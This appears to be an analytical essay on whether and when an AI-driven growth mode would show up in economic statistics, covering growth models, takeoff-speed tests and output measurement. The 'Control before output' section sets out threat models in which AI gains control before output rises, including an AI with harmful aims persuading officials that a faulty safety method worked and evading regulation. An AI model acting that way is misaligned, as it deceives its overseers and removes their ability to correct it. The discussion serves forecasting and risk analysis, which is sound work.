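| 10.2 | 90% | 90% |

The new part doubles every year. The total's growth rate hardly changes for seven years, then rises from 4% to more than 50% over the next seven. While the new part's share of the total is small, it grows tenfold about every three and a half years.

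Ordinary fluctuations in economic growth hide the early stages of an AI-driven mode. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027 (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). The forecast fall of 0.4 percentage points in 2026, which the IMF linked to war and expensive oil, would offset the growth from a part of the economy that makes up 0.4% of output and doubles every year.

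Paul Christiano made a similar calculation in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. If an automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years, it adds about 5 percentage points to growth once it makes up a tenth of output, and after another year or two it adds about 10. He suggested that apparent breaks in the historical record may have arisen the same way, when a small group grew faster than the rest of the world for a long time before it was large enough to affect world growth noticeably. But he also expected AI to depend on the rest of the economy enough to make a very abrupt change unlikely.

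### When prices fall

The example's weak point is its fixed prices, because things that become abundant usually get cheaper. A part's share of output is its share of spending, which is price times quantity. If the new part's price falls fast enough to keep its share at 1%, it can double every year for ever and total growth will stay at about 3.7%. (The figure is below 4% because the price also falls during the year.)

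Hanson's CES formula, (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), covers the range of possibilities, where x is the new part and y is the rest. Every case in the next table starts with the new part at a 1% share and doubling yearly, while the rest grows 3% a year.

| Value of a | Share after 5 years | Total growth in the following year | Share after 10 years | Total growth in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 24% | 89% | 89% |
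| 0.5 | 5% | 7% | 22% | 21% |
| close to 0 | 1% | 3.7% | 1% | 3.7% |
| −1 | 0.04% | 3.0% | almost 0 | 3.0% |

When a is 1, the new output can replace the old and its relative price doesn't fall. When a is −1, the two kinds of output complement each other, so the price of the abundant one falls so far that it makes up almost none of spending. Hanson's best fit for a in the change from farming to industry was 0.094. At that value, the new output would take about 38 years to go from 1% to 10% of spending, compared with 3.6 years if a were 1.

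Economists call the shrinking share of cheap activities a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Davidson gives a rough example in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. World output was about $100 trillion, and about half of it paid for labour, so AI that automated a fifth of that work could add about $10 trillion a year. Once machines did the work cheaply, people would spend a smaller share of their income on it, but output would be about $10 trillion higher. An activity's share of spending can therefore be small either before or after it produces a large gain.

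### Hanson's search rule

Hanson uses the same reasoning to suggest how to find a new mode early. If the mode starts as a small part of the old economy and keeps its pace, it must already be growing at the rate the whole economy will reach later, so one can look for a part of the old economy that is growing that fast.

A count of scientific journals might have revealed the industrial mode early on, when even perfect output figures would not have. By the historian Derek de Solla Price's figures, the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output needed around a century to double. Hanson's sum of exponentials also has industry doubling every 15 years, but in that fit industry made up only about 0.3% of world output in 1750 and added little more than a hundredth of a percentage point to growth.

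Hanson says the match supports his reading only weakly, and there are good reasons to agree. He already knew the doubling times he hoped to match when he looked for a measure. He also had several measures to choose from, including "important" discoveries, which doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers, which doubled every 10. His two models give doubling times for industry of 15 and 6.3 years, so at least one measure was likely to come close to one of them.

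Someone applying the rule in 1740 would have predicted a mode half as fast as the one that came, because journals and scientific societies doubled only every 30 years between about 1650 and 1750. Journals also never became a large part of output, so the arithmetic of shares does not apply to them. At best they were a sign of something broader, such as specialists sharing what they learn.

Growth in research may also have run into the limit that Hanson's theory predicts. An activity that costs money cannot keep growing several times as fast as the economy that pays for it. Hanson wrote in a 1998 mailing-list exchange that he thought academic publishing had doubled every decade for about 150 years but had recently slowed as universities reached their budget limits. A correspondent calculated that this would mean about 32,000 times as many papers a year as in 1848. Hanson then checked Price's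 book, which reported that the number of journals doubled every 15 years.

Using the rule today requires guessing how fast the next mode will grow. Hanson's CES model suggests a doubling time of about two weeks, and no known measure of AI grows that fast. The stock of AI chips doubles in about eight months, and Epoch AI's estimate of the world's capacity to run AI agents doubles in under six. Both would qualify if the next mode doubled in about a year, as Binder estimates for an economy that reproduces its own equipment with free labour. But a search for anything doubling in a year or two would also have picked out computing in the 1950s, and computing has not yet produced a new growth mode.

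### Fast growers that stayed small

Nobody has counted how many fast-growing activities never became a growth mode. Hanson writes that such processes "almost always slow down" when the size of the economy begins to limit them. He thinks only a handful of the thousands of large changes in economic history were fundamental. If a thousand activities had at some time grown ten times as fast as the economy, and two had become farming and industry, fast growth alone would justify only a 0.2% probability that an activity will become a growth mode.

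That comparison understates AI's prospects, because most fast-growing activities are tiny. The number of mechanical calculators doubled every three years from 1900 to 1920, yet the world still spent very little on them. AI spending was approaching 1% of gross world product in 2026, when the largest cloud companies had been raising their investment by about 70% a year. Probably few activities have grown that fast at that size, so there are few historical cases from which to calculate a probability.

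Participants in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* also disagreed about what normally happens to a new industry. One thought most industries grow fast, level off and often decline. Christiano replied that this describes adoption, which has to stop when everyone has the product, and that productivity in farming, manufacturing, batteries and computer chips has improved fairly continuously for decades or longer. Another comment cited research on the prices of chemicals and other goods, some of which fell exponentially for over 30 years, but a follow-up noted that many of the charts looked like curves levelling off.

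AI spending measures adoption, so within a few years either growth in that spending has to slow or the economy has to grow faster.

### An expected order

An AI-driven mode should appear first in the series where AI already makes up the largest share. This gives a rough order, with computing power first and population last, but every step also depends on an assumption about how AI spreads.

Computing power would change first because developers have to install chips before they can train or run AI on them. This assumes that better AI will keep requiring more computation.

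**AI research work** comes next if AI can do research on AI before it can do most other jobs. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson assumes that this work is somewhat easier to automate than work in the wider economy. If it is much easier, AI in his model does most AI research by the time it can do a fifth of the mental work elsewhere. A count of chips would not show this change. Suppose that the computing power used for training grows 2.5-fold a year and better methods double what each unit of computing can achieve, for a combined fivefold improvement. If AI doubles the pace at which methods improve, their yearly gain becomes fourfold and the combined improvement tenfold, with the same growth in computing power.

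**AI investment and revenue** should follow, provided that developers sell their improved models and that investors expect the sales to last.

**Electricity** comes after that because companies buy chips months before they switch them on. Data centres, including those that do little AI work, use 1.7% of the world's electricity, while AI spending is under 1% of world output. If both grew equally fast, the growth would show up in world electricity use slightly sooner than in world output. This assumes the number of tasks grows faster than the electricity needed for each task falls.

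Gross world product would change once AI's output, not just spending on AI, made up several per cent of the total. This assumes that businesses reorganise to use AI and that prices do not fall as fast as quantities rise.

**Output per person** would change at almost the same time as GWP, and which changes first depends on the dating rule. In the fixed-price example, with population growing by 0.83% a year, GWP growth passes 5% about seven months before growth in output per person does. If the rule is instead a doubling of the old growth rate, output per person meets it about six months before GWP, because it starts from a lower rate.

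**Human population** comes last, if it changes at all, because nothing in the other steps leads people to have more children.

### What would change the order

If the order groups investment with revenue, it has already failed in one place. Investment in AI chips surged in 2023, well before anyone had good evidence that AI was speeding up research. Investors act on expectations, so investment can rise before every other series except perhaps computing power, which it pays for. Revenue from people using AI is a better guide to what AI can already do.

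A discovery that made AI much cheaper to train would speed up research before computing power, and could delay the rise in electricity use. If a developer kept its best models for its own research, or a government restricted their sale, research could speed up long before revenue did. But if AI research turned out to depend on slow, expensive experiments while office work was easy to automate, output and revenue might speed up first.

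Output could also change earlier if the new part of the economy were concentrated in one country. Suppose all of the new part in the example belongs to a country that produces a quarter of world output. It would then make up 4% of that country's economy when it made up 1% of the world's. It would reach 10% of the country's economy in about a year and a half, two years before it reached 10% of the world's, so the country's output per person would speed up before GWP. If an AI-driven mode depended on robots and factories, electricity and output would change earlier and together. Population would change first only if a disaster killed a large number of people.

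### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence on research speed covers one company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at the developer Anthropic. Its team studied data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up.

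The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what the team had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) separate out AI's part in the central estimate. They calculate that AI alone makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (2 to the power of 0.8 is about the same.) Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to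 arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, by contrast found no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. By late November, however, the laboratory's chief was calling AI's help in building new models a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

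Both findings can be right. The companies use different models and tests, and a speed-up of 1.1, at the bottom of METR's range, would be hard to distinguish from no speed-up. Writing code is only part of research, so a company can automate most of its coding and still wait just as long for experiments to finish. For now, the evidence for a speed-up at one leading developer is stronger than the evidence for one across the field.

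The start date also depends on the dating rule. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace of progress sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. By the dominance rule, however, the new era has not begun. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, it accounts for 0.7/1.7 of that progress, or about 41%. AI's share exceeds half only when the factor passes 2.

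Forecasters had already used a method close to Hanson's search rule. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) took the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers and subtracted 1 to isolate AI's contribution. If an engineer works 1.5 times as fast, the value is 0.5. After three doublings the value is 4, and the engineer works five times as fast. They estimate how long the value takes to double and extend the trend to the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. They also tried revenue, but prefer the measure based on coding. Like Hanson's rule, the method works only if the new part keeps growing at the same rate.

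### Readings from late 2026

Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, so its sales are a timely measure of investment in AI. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports sales of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 93% of them from data centres. The latest official American productivity figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), measure output per hour worked, which can rise without any change in output per person if people work less.

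| Quantity | Latest reading | Comparison | New pace? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 | General-purpose computing grew 58% a year in 1986–2007 | Yes for AI chips, unclear for all computing | Epoch AI; Hilbert and López |
| AI research work | 1.7 times as fast at Anthropic because of AI; no significant speed-up at Google DeepMind | Each company's own earlier pace | Disputed | Lifland and colleagues; Decrypt |
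| AI investment | Nvidia's quarterly revenue up 103% in a year | World output up about 3% | Yes | Xinhua |
| Electricity | American use up 2% in 2025 | Less than a third of that rate over the previous decade | Yes in the United States, not clearly in the world | IEA |
| GWP | Up 3.1% in 2026 (forecast) | Up 3.5% in 2025 | No | Lawder |
| Output per hour, United States | Up 2.4% in the year to the third quarter | 2.2% a year since 1947 | No | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
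| Human population | Up 0.83% in 2026 | Over 2% in 1963 | No, still slowing | Statistics Times |

The pattern in the table fits the expected order, with clear changes near the top and none near the bottom. It would look much the same if AI were another fast-growing industry about to level off, so the table is not yet enough to distinguish a new mode from a boom.

Nvidia expects slower growth. It forecasts sales of about $130 billion in the next quarter, a rise of 12%, or about 59% a year if repeated each quarter. For the following financial year it expects growth of about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). At that rate, revenue would double in 15 months instead of 12. Revenue understates the growth in computing power sold. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, as Epoch AI estimates, doubling revenue in a year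 means selling about 2.6 times as much computing power.

American productivity growth is harder to interpret than its steady yearly figure suggests. The bureau first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, then revised this to 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. It also raised its full-year estimate from the figure in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The 1.3-point revision to the quarter is larger than the 0.8-point difference between average growth since late 2019 (2.3% a year) and average growth from 2007 to 2019 (1.5%). That difference is also poor evidence of an AI effect, because the faster period began years before businesses used AI much.

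In the same release, productivity in corporations outside finance rose by 5.0% over the year, while manufacturing productivity fell slightly. Workers received 52.7% of output as pay, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share would be expected to fall if machines were replacing labour, but it could also fall for other reasons, including higher profits for companies that sell to the AI industry.

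### Building AI and using it

Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on building AI, not what AI produces. National accounts count a new data centre as output when it is built, even if nobody ever uses it. Customers' use of the AI adds to output later, when it helps them produce more.

Construction can therefore raise GWP growth even if no new growth mode has begun. If AI spending rose by 70% to reach $1 trillion in 2026, the increase was about $410 billion, or 0.4% of world output. That could account for at most about 0.4 points of the year's 3.1% growth, and less if companies cut other investment to pay for it. If spending then stayed at $1 trillion, it would add nothing to growth in 2027, and if it halved, it would subtract about half a point, even if people were getting more use out of AI than ever.

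The IMF describes AI in 2026 mainly as a source of demand. Drawing on the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), Lawder reported that AI investment had raised growth forecasts, especially for countries that supply the hardware, such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. Kurtenbach (2026) notes in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that the forecasts also assume the boom in demand will moderate. There is less evidence that AI increases what the economy can supply. The IMF cites studies in which AI makes particular tasks much more efficient, but finds limited effects in data for whole economies.

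Construction leads to faster growth only if its results pay for more construction, which is the reinvestment loop that Davidson and Roodman describe. Until AI earns enough to fund its own expansion, the money has to come from the rest of the economy or from lenders, and either can stop providing it.

The IMF has also estimated the effect of high returns, in a scenario where companies build more AI than expected and productivity gains are larger and come sooner. World output in 2029 is 0.6% higher than in the main forecast, or about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year, according to the China Securities Journal (中国证券报), in *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). In the fixed-price example, where AI's output starts at 1% of the total and doubles every year, world output after three years is 6.3% higher than it would be if everything had grown by 3%. The gain in the IMF's optimistic case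 is therefore about a tenth of what the early years of a new growth mode would bring, if AI's output were already 1% of the total and its price held up.

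## Whether world output would register an AI-driven mode

World output grew at its usual pace in 2025 and 2026, while spending on AI surged. This is evidence against a new growth mode only if output would speed up early in such a mode. Paul Christiano thinks it probably would. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the most important events could happen before output speeds up, and the economist Philip Trammell doubts that gross world product, as statisticians calculate it, has to reflect the change at all.

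### A slow takeoff, measured by output

Researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. They argued for years about whether it would be fast or slow without a clear way to distinguish the two. Christiano proposed a test, which AI Impacts quotes: a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

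Even the "slow" case would be fast by historical standards. Output has to grow by 19% a year to double in four years, and its fastest doubling so far took about 15 years. In Christiano's list of doublings since the year 1, each took at least a third as long as the one before. A jump from 20-year doublings straight to a one-year doubling would be much sharper than any of those changes.

One advantage of output as a measure is that it adds up everything people pay for, so nobody has to decide in advance which abilities of AI matter. It is also hard to fake, because an impressive demonstration adds nothing to output until somebody buys the result. The prediction rests on Christiano's expectation, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, that weaker AI systems will have transformed the world before anyone builds a very powerful one. If a system that can do every job is very valuable, a slightly worse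 one that arrives two years earlier should be worth a large fraction as much, and companies will sell it.

The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually and still barely affect output until just before it transforms the economy. A reply, apparently by Christiano, works out when that would happen. Suppose AI replaces people perfectly, so that world output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1 unit a year, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, since the total then goes from 2 units to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was only 1/81 of a unit, so the total has very nearly doubled over those four years. Any growth in human output moves the result towards a slow takeoff.

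If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only half as much as people do. World output has then risen by about 50% over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast. If AI output less than doubles each year, world output never doubles in a year.

Christiano has become less confident in a slow takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gave his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff as about a third. In a later reply he put it at 40% to 50%, mostly in cases close to the boundary between slow and fast. He still expected people and AI to produce more together than separately, which would raise output earlier. Another commenter thought this effect was small enough to ignore.

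### Control before output

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), argues that forecasters who use output are tracking the wrong quantity. For someone trying to prevent an AI disaster, the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. This loss would probably be gradual, and it could happen well before anyone noticed a takeover.

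The next premise is that faster growth would result from more capable AI. Kokotajlo considers space mining, fusion power and 3D printing, and thinks it very unlikely that any of them will speed up the world economy within twenty years. An AI-induced point of no return would also result from more capable AI, but the abilities that lead to it may differ from those that raise output, and so may the delays before they take effect. Anyone who uses output as a stand-in for the point of no return therefore has to show that both the abilities and the delays match.

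Kokotajlo gives several ways in which control could come first:

- **Cost.** AI has to be cheaper than human workers to transform the economy, but a political faction could afford a single brilliant adviser that costs a million dollars a day to run.
- **Speed.** Companies need years to design products and build factories, while Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two.
- **Persuasion.** An AI with harmful aims might only have to convince officials that a faulty safety method had worked.
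- **Secrecy.** Rival powers could keep their best systems off the market.

Kokotajlo later added the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that regulation could keep AI from transforming the economy until AI was powerful enough to get around the rules. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* applies the same idea to housing and medicine, and asks which statistic would have shown computers replacing typists. A count of typists would have shown it, which is a reason to track particular jobs alongside total output.

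These premises show that the two dates could differ, but not which comes first, as Kokotajlo accepts in the essay. The list of scenarios is meant to make an early loss of control plausible, but one could easily write a list for the opposite order, in which companies sell useful AI for years before any system could outmanoeuvre a government. In a later review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo goes further and says that the point of no return will probably come before output accelerates. Christiano was still unconvinced. He expected AI products to take far less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could deploy each generation widely before a much better one arrived.

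### Europe in 1700, and the leading country

Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. In Roodman's series, world output then still seemed to be on its trend since antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Someone waiting for world output to accelerate would have missed the period in which Europe's dominance became very hard to reverse.

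A commenter replied that the leading countries were already growing unusually fast. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76% between 1700 and 1820. The world's population grew by only 0.18% a year between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo pointed to earlier centuries in which world output had grown faster than 0.14% a year. The commenter answered that those periods were short, while Britain had kept up its pace for 500 years that included the Black Death. At 0.14% a year, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BCE and 1000 CE.

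Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than GWP, and that the example supported the essay less than it had seemed to. Another reader suggested using the share prices of AI companies, since investors try to anticipate future profits. Kokotajlo thought share prices were an even better measure.

The reply is strong for Britain but weaker for the conquests. Spain had taken Mexico and Peru by the middle of the sixteenth century, but by the same commenter's figures Spain's population grew by 0.13% a year from 1500 to 1700, hardly faster than the 0.11% a year of the previous five centuries. Watching the leading country would have given an early warning only to someone who knew to watch Britain. Choosing what to watch is easier for AI, because a few companies in a few countries do most of the work on it.

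### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo's essay mentions an earlier argument that anyone who saw a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 should see nearly a 50% chance of 8% world growth by 2025. World output grew by 3.5% in 2025, so on this reasoning transformative AI by 2032 should now look very unlikely. Yet forecasters at the AI Futures Project have brought their dates forward, mainly because AI seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic. Their forecasts could be wrong, but AI became much more capable without the growth in output that was supposed to come first, which favours Kokotajlo's claim that AI capability and output growth are only loosely connected.

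Christiano's side can point out that spending on AI is already near 1% of world output, before AI can replace most workers. In the reply attributed to him, the main test is revenue. If AI revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before the technology becomes transformative, a slow takeoff is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, whether a slow takeoff is likely depends on how one values speculative investments in AI.

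The reply also predicts that some measures will show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, and the latest figures already differ in this way. Investment by the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70% a year, and at that pace AI would never make world output double in a year. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, well above the threefold boundary.

Early dates for transformative AI leave little room for a slow takeoff. If the first one-year doubling of output began in January 2029, a slow takeoff would require a four-year doubling to finish by the end of 2028. Output grew by 3.5% in 2025 and is forecast to grow by 3.1% in 2026, so it would have to grow by an average of 37% a year in 2027 and 2028. The IMF expects 3.4% for 2027. If the one-year doubling began in the late 2030s, there would be plenty of time for a four-year doubling first.

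None of these figures bears on Kokotajlo's central claim, because no statistic measures how much influence people still have over the outcome.

### One example, three growth rates

The argument so far has assumed that GWP would show faster growth if it happened. John Wentworth's *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) disputes this. American output has risen about sixfold since 1960 by the official figures, but Wentworth thinks the equivalent of a laptop, a smartphone or an internet connection would have cost at least a hundred times the average yearly income in 1960, if anyone could have supplied it at all.

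Wentworth explains the gap with an economy that produces only apples and brass. At first people buy three units of each at $1 a unit. Then a new technique cuts the price of brass to ten cents, and they buy 15 units of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. At the old prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50. Both calculations use the same quantities, but the second values brass at a tenth of its old price.

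Statistical agencies now commonly calculate growth from each year to the next with up-to-date prices and link the results, rather than choosing a single base year. Economists call this chaining, and the United States adopted it in 1996. One version, the Fisher index, takes the geometric mean of growth at the earlier year's prices and at the later year's. The table extends Wentworth's example by letting brass output rise fivefold and its price fall tenfold every year.

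| Year | Units of brass | Brass's share of spending | Growth at last year's prices | Growth at this year's prices | Growth by the Fisher index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 50% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 15 | 33% | 200% | 36% | 102% |
| 2 | 75 | 20% | 133% | 19% | 67% |
| 3 | 375 | 11% | 80% | 10% | 41% |
| 4 | 1,875 | 6% | 44% | 5% | 23% |

Over the four years, output rises 313-fold at year-0 prices, 5.8-fold in a chained index, and 6% at year-4 prices. Measured growth slows in every column, although brass production never slows.

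Wentworth concludes that output figures mostly track the goods that technology has changed least. Real output would look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, because statisticians would calculate it at the prices that prevailed afterwards, when some goods, such as old master paintings, would still be scarce. This is right for a series at fixed recent prices, but a commenter on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* objected that chaining is now standard. The commenter added that the American statistics bureau introduced it because falling computer prices had made this problem urgent. A chained series would show the first years of an AI boom, while the new goods still had a large share of spending, and would then give those goods less and less weight.

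The choice of method affects measured growth in ordinary periods too. In *Measuring Aggregate Economic Activity*, Valentinyi, Duernecker and Herrendorf find that growth rates in the postwar United States differed considerably between the Fisher index and measures that value output in units of consumption.

### Full automation and new goods

DeLong's quality adjustment was meant to account for goods that people in the past could not buy. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that new goods cause a problem that better data would not solve. Real output is a consistent measure if everyone has the same tastes and divides spending in the same proportions at every level of income. But people spend a smaller share on food as they get richer, so measured growth depends on the order in which goods become available.

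In Trammell's example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, which grow by 1% a year. People are better off, because they have as much food as before and music as well. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their income on music, and since measured growth is an average weighted by spending, it falls from 5% towards 1%. If the quartets then disappear, measured output falls. People have the same food they would have had without the quartets, but measured output is lower than if nobody had invented them.

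This makes the effect of full automation ambiguous. If robots can make everything, including more robots, output should grow as fast as they multiply. If each robot can build two more in a year and half of all production goes into new robots, the number of robots doubles every year, and so does output. Trammell sees no low ceiling on how fast robots could multiply, since octopuses can reproduce 250,000-fold a year. He considers the argument powerful, but it assumes that people keep buying the same mix of goods.

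Books are an example of how the mix could change. Anyone can now open unlimited digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* for free, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. In Trammell's model, every good in turn becomes free and unlimited. By the time each one does, people have moved their spending to newer goods, and measured growth stays constant forever.

These examples depend on new goods growing more slowly than old ones at the right moment. Trammell suggests they might, because a wider range of goods spreads research more thinly and because producers learn slowly while they make only small quantities. Neither reason shows that the effect would be large enough to hide full automation. Trammell gives a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, permanently holds growth back before it has risen more than tenfold.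 Overall, he thinks growth is equally likely to peak above or below ten times its present rate.

Ten times the present growth rate is about 30% a year, which would double world output every 2.6 years. If growth peaked there, output would never double in a single year. Christiano's test depends on a one-year doubling, so it could not be applied even if machines had completely taken over production.

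Trammell rejects going back to fixed old prices. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at today's prices would rise enormously, but the economy would not have changed in any important way. He suggests different series for different purposes. Energy use would track how fast people consume the resources of the universe, and a measure based on interest rates and the value people place on their lives would track well-being. Real output might track how fast the world seems to be changing.

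### Tasks that machines cannot yet do

Output can also lag behind AI, even if there are no new goods, when some necessary work is hard to automate. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and machines can do 80 of them instantly. Workers still need 20 hours for each job, so they can finish at most five times as many jobs, however much the machines improve at their share.

If the whole economy worked like this, most of the gain would come from the last tasks to be automated. Automating the first tenth of all tasks would raise output by 11%. Going from half to six-tenths would raise it by 25%, and from eight-tenths to nine-tenths by 100%. A steady advance in what machines can do would therefore appear in output as slow growth followed by a sudden jump.

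Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links" and build a growth model around them, fitted to past automation. Growth in their model accelerates, but very slowly, because even after machines take over most tasks, output still depends on work done by people, who improve slowly. This would explain why a new mode might take a long time to appear in GWP. Their result applies only while weak links remain, whereas Trammell's new goods could hold down measured growth even after machines do everything.

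Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy tries to avoid these delays by measuring tasks instead of output. It considers defining takeoff as the time growth takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year. This would be easy to measure, but the report notes that bottlenecks could keep growth slow despite explosive progress in AI. Its main measure is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of mental tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find automation profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the work.

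Davidson chose 20% because a single success, such as self-driving vehicles, could account for 5%, while at 50% the world might already have been transformed. Davidson's best guess is that the harder goal requires 10,000 times as much computing power as the easier one, adjusted for better methods. A simple calculation gives a gap of about eight years between the two goals with human investment alone. When AI helps to improve chips and software, the gap is about five years in the model's best-guess scenario, and the median over many combinations of assumptions is about three. Davidson's personal estimate has the same median, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

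The measure weights each task by its economic value in 2020. A task therefore keeps its weight after machines make it almost free, which removes the problem with brass. But the measure leaves out tasks invented since 2020, and nobody publishes a running count of the share that AI could automate. The measure also doesn't track skill at deception or persuasion, and these skills matter in some of Kokotajlo's scenarios. Davidson does think, though, that by the end of the period AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to.

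### Counting digital minds

Every series that includes population assumes that statisticians know whom to count. That could become uncertain if some AI systems came to have experiences or interests of their own. Roodman raises this possibility while asking what a forecast of near-infinite output could mean. He suggests that a century from now an AI might do the economic modelling, and that it might include in GWP the welfare of artificial minds, which would presumably far outnumber people.

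Current growth models generally treat AI as capital, like a machine. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which this capital in effect copies itself, which typically raises growth and lowers workers' share of income. If economists classed AI as labour instead, they would record the cost of running it as wages, and labour's share might not fall.

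The next table shows how counting digital minds changes the main series. It starts from 8.3 billion people and a GWP of $100 trillion, and assumes that digital minds raise GWP tenfold. DeLong's technology index is output per person times the square root of population, scaled here to equal 1 at the start.

| How statisticians count | Population | Output per person | Technology index |
|---|---|---|---|
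| At the start, no digital minds | 8.3 billion | $12,000 | 1 |
| 830 billion digital minds, as capital | 8.3 billion | $120,000 | 10 |
| 830 billion digital minds, as people | 838 billion | $1,200 | 1 |
| 8.3 billion digital minds at 100 times the speed, as people | 16.6 billion | $60,000 | 7 |

If digital minds are counted as capital, output per person rises tenfold and population stays flat. If they are counted as people, population rises a hundredfold, output per person falls by 90%, and the technology index hardly changes. In the last row, fewer and faster minds do the same amount of thinking, and the figures differ again. There is no obvious rule for choosing between these ways of counting, since one AI model can run as millions of copies that start and stop within minutes.

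GWP is less sensitive to whether digital minds are treated as people, but it would change too. National accounts count the electricity that households use, but not the electricity that companies use to make their products, because the price of the products already covers it. If running the digital minds took $300 trillion of electricity and other supplies a year, treating them as people would reclassify those supplies as consumption and raise GWP from $1,000 trillion to $1,300 trillion.

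Whether the new mode resembled farming or industry could even depend on how statisticians classified digital minds. If owners made another copy whenever a digital mind earned more than it cost to run, competition would push its earnings down towards that cost. Statisticians who counted the copies as people would then see a return to Malthusian conditions, with a growing population and income per person near its floor, while those who counted them as capital would see a small human population with rapidly rising output per person.
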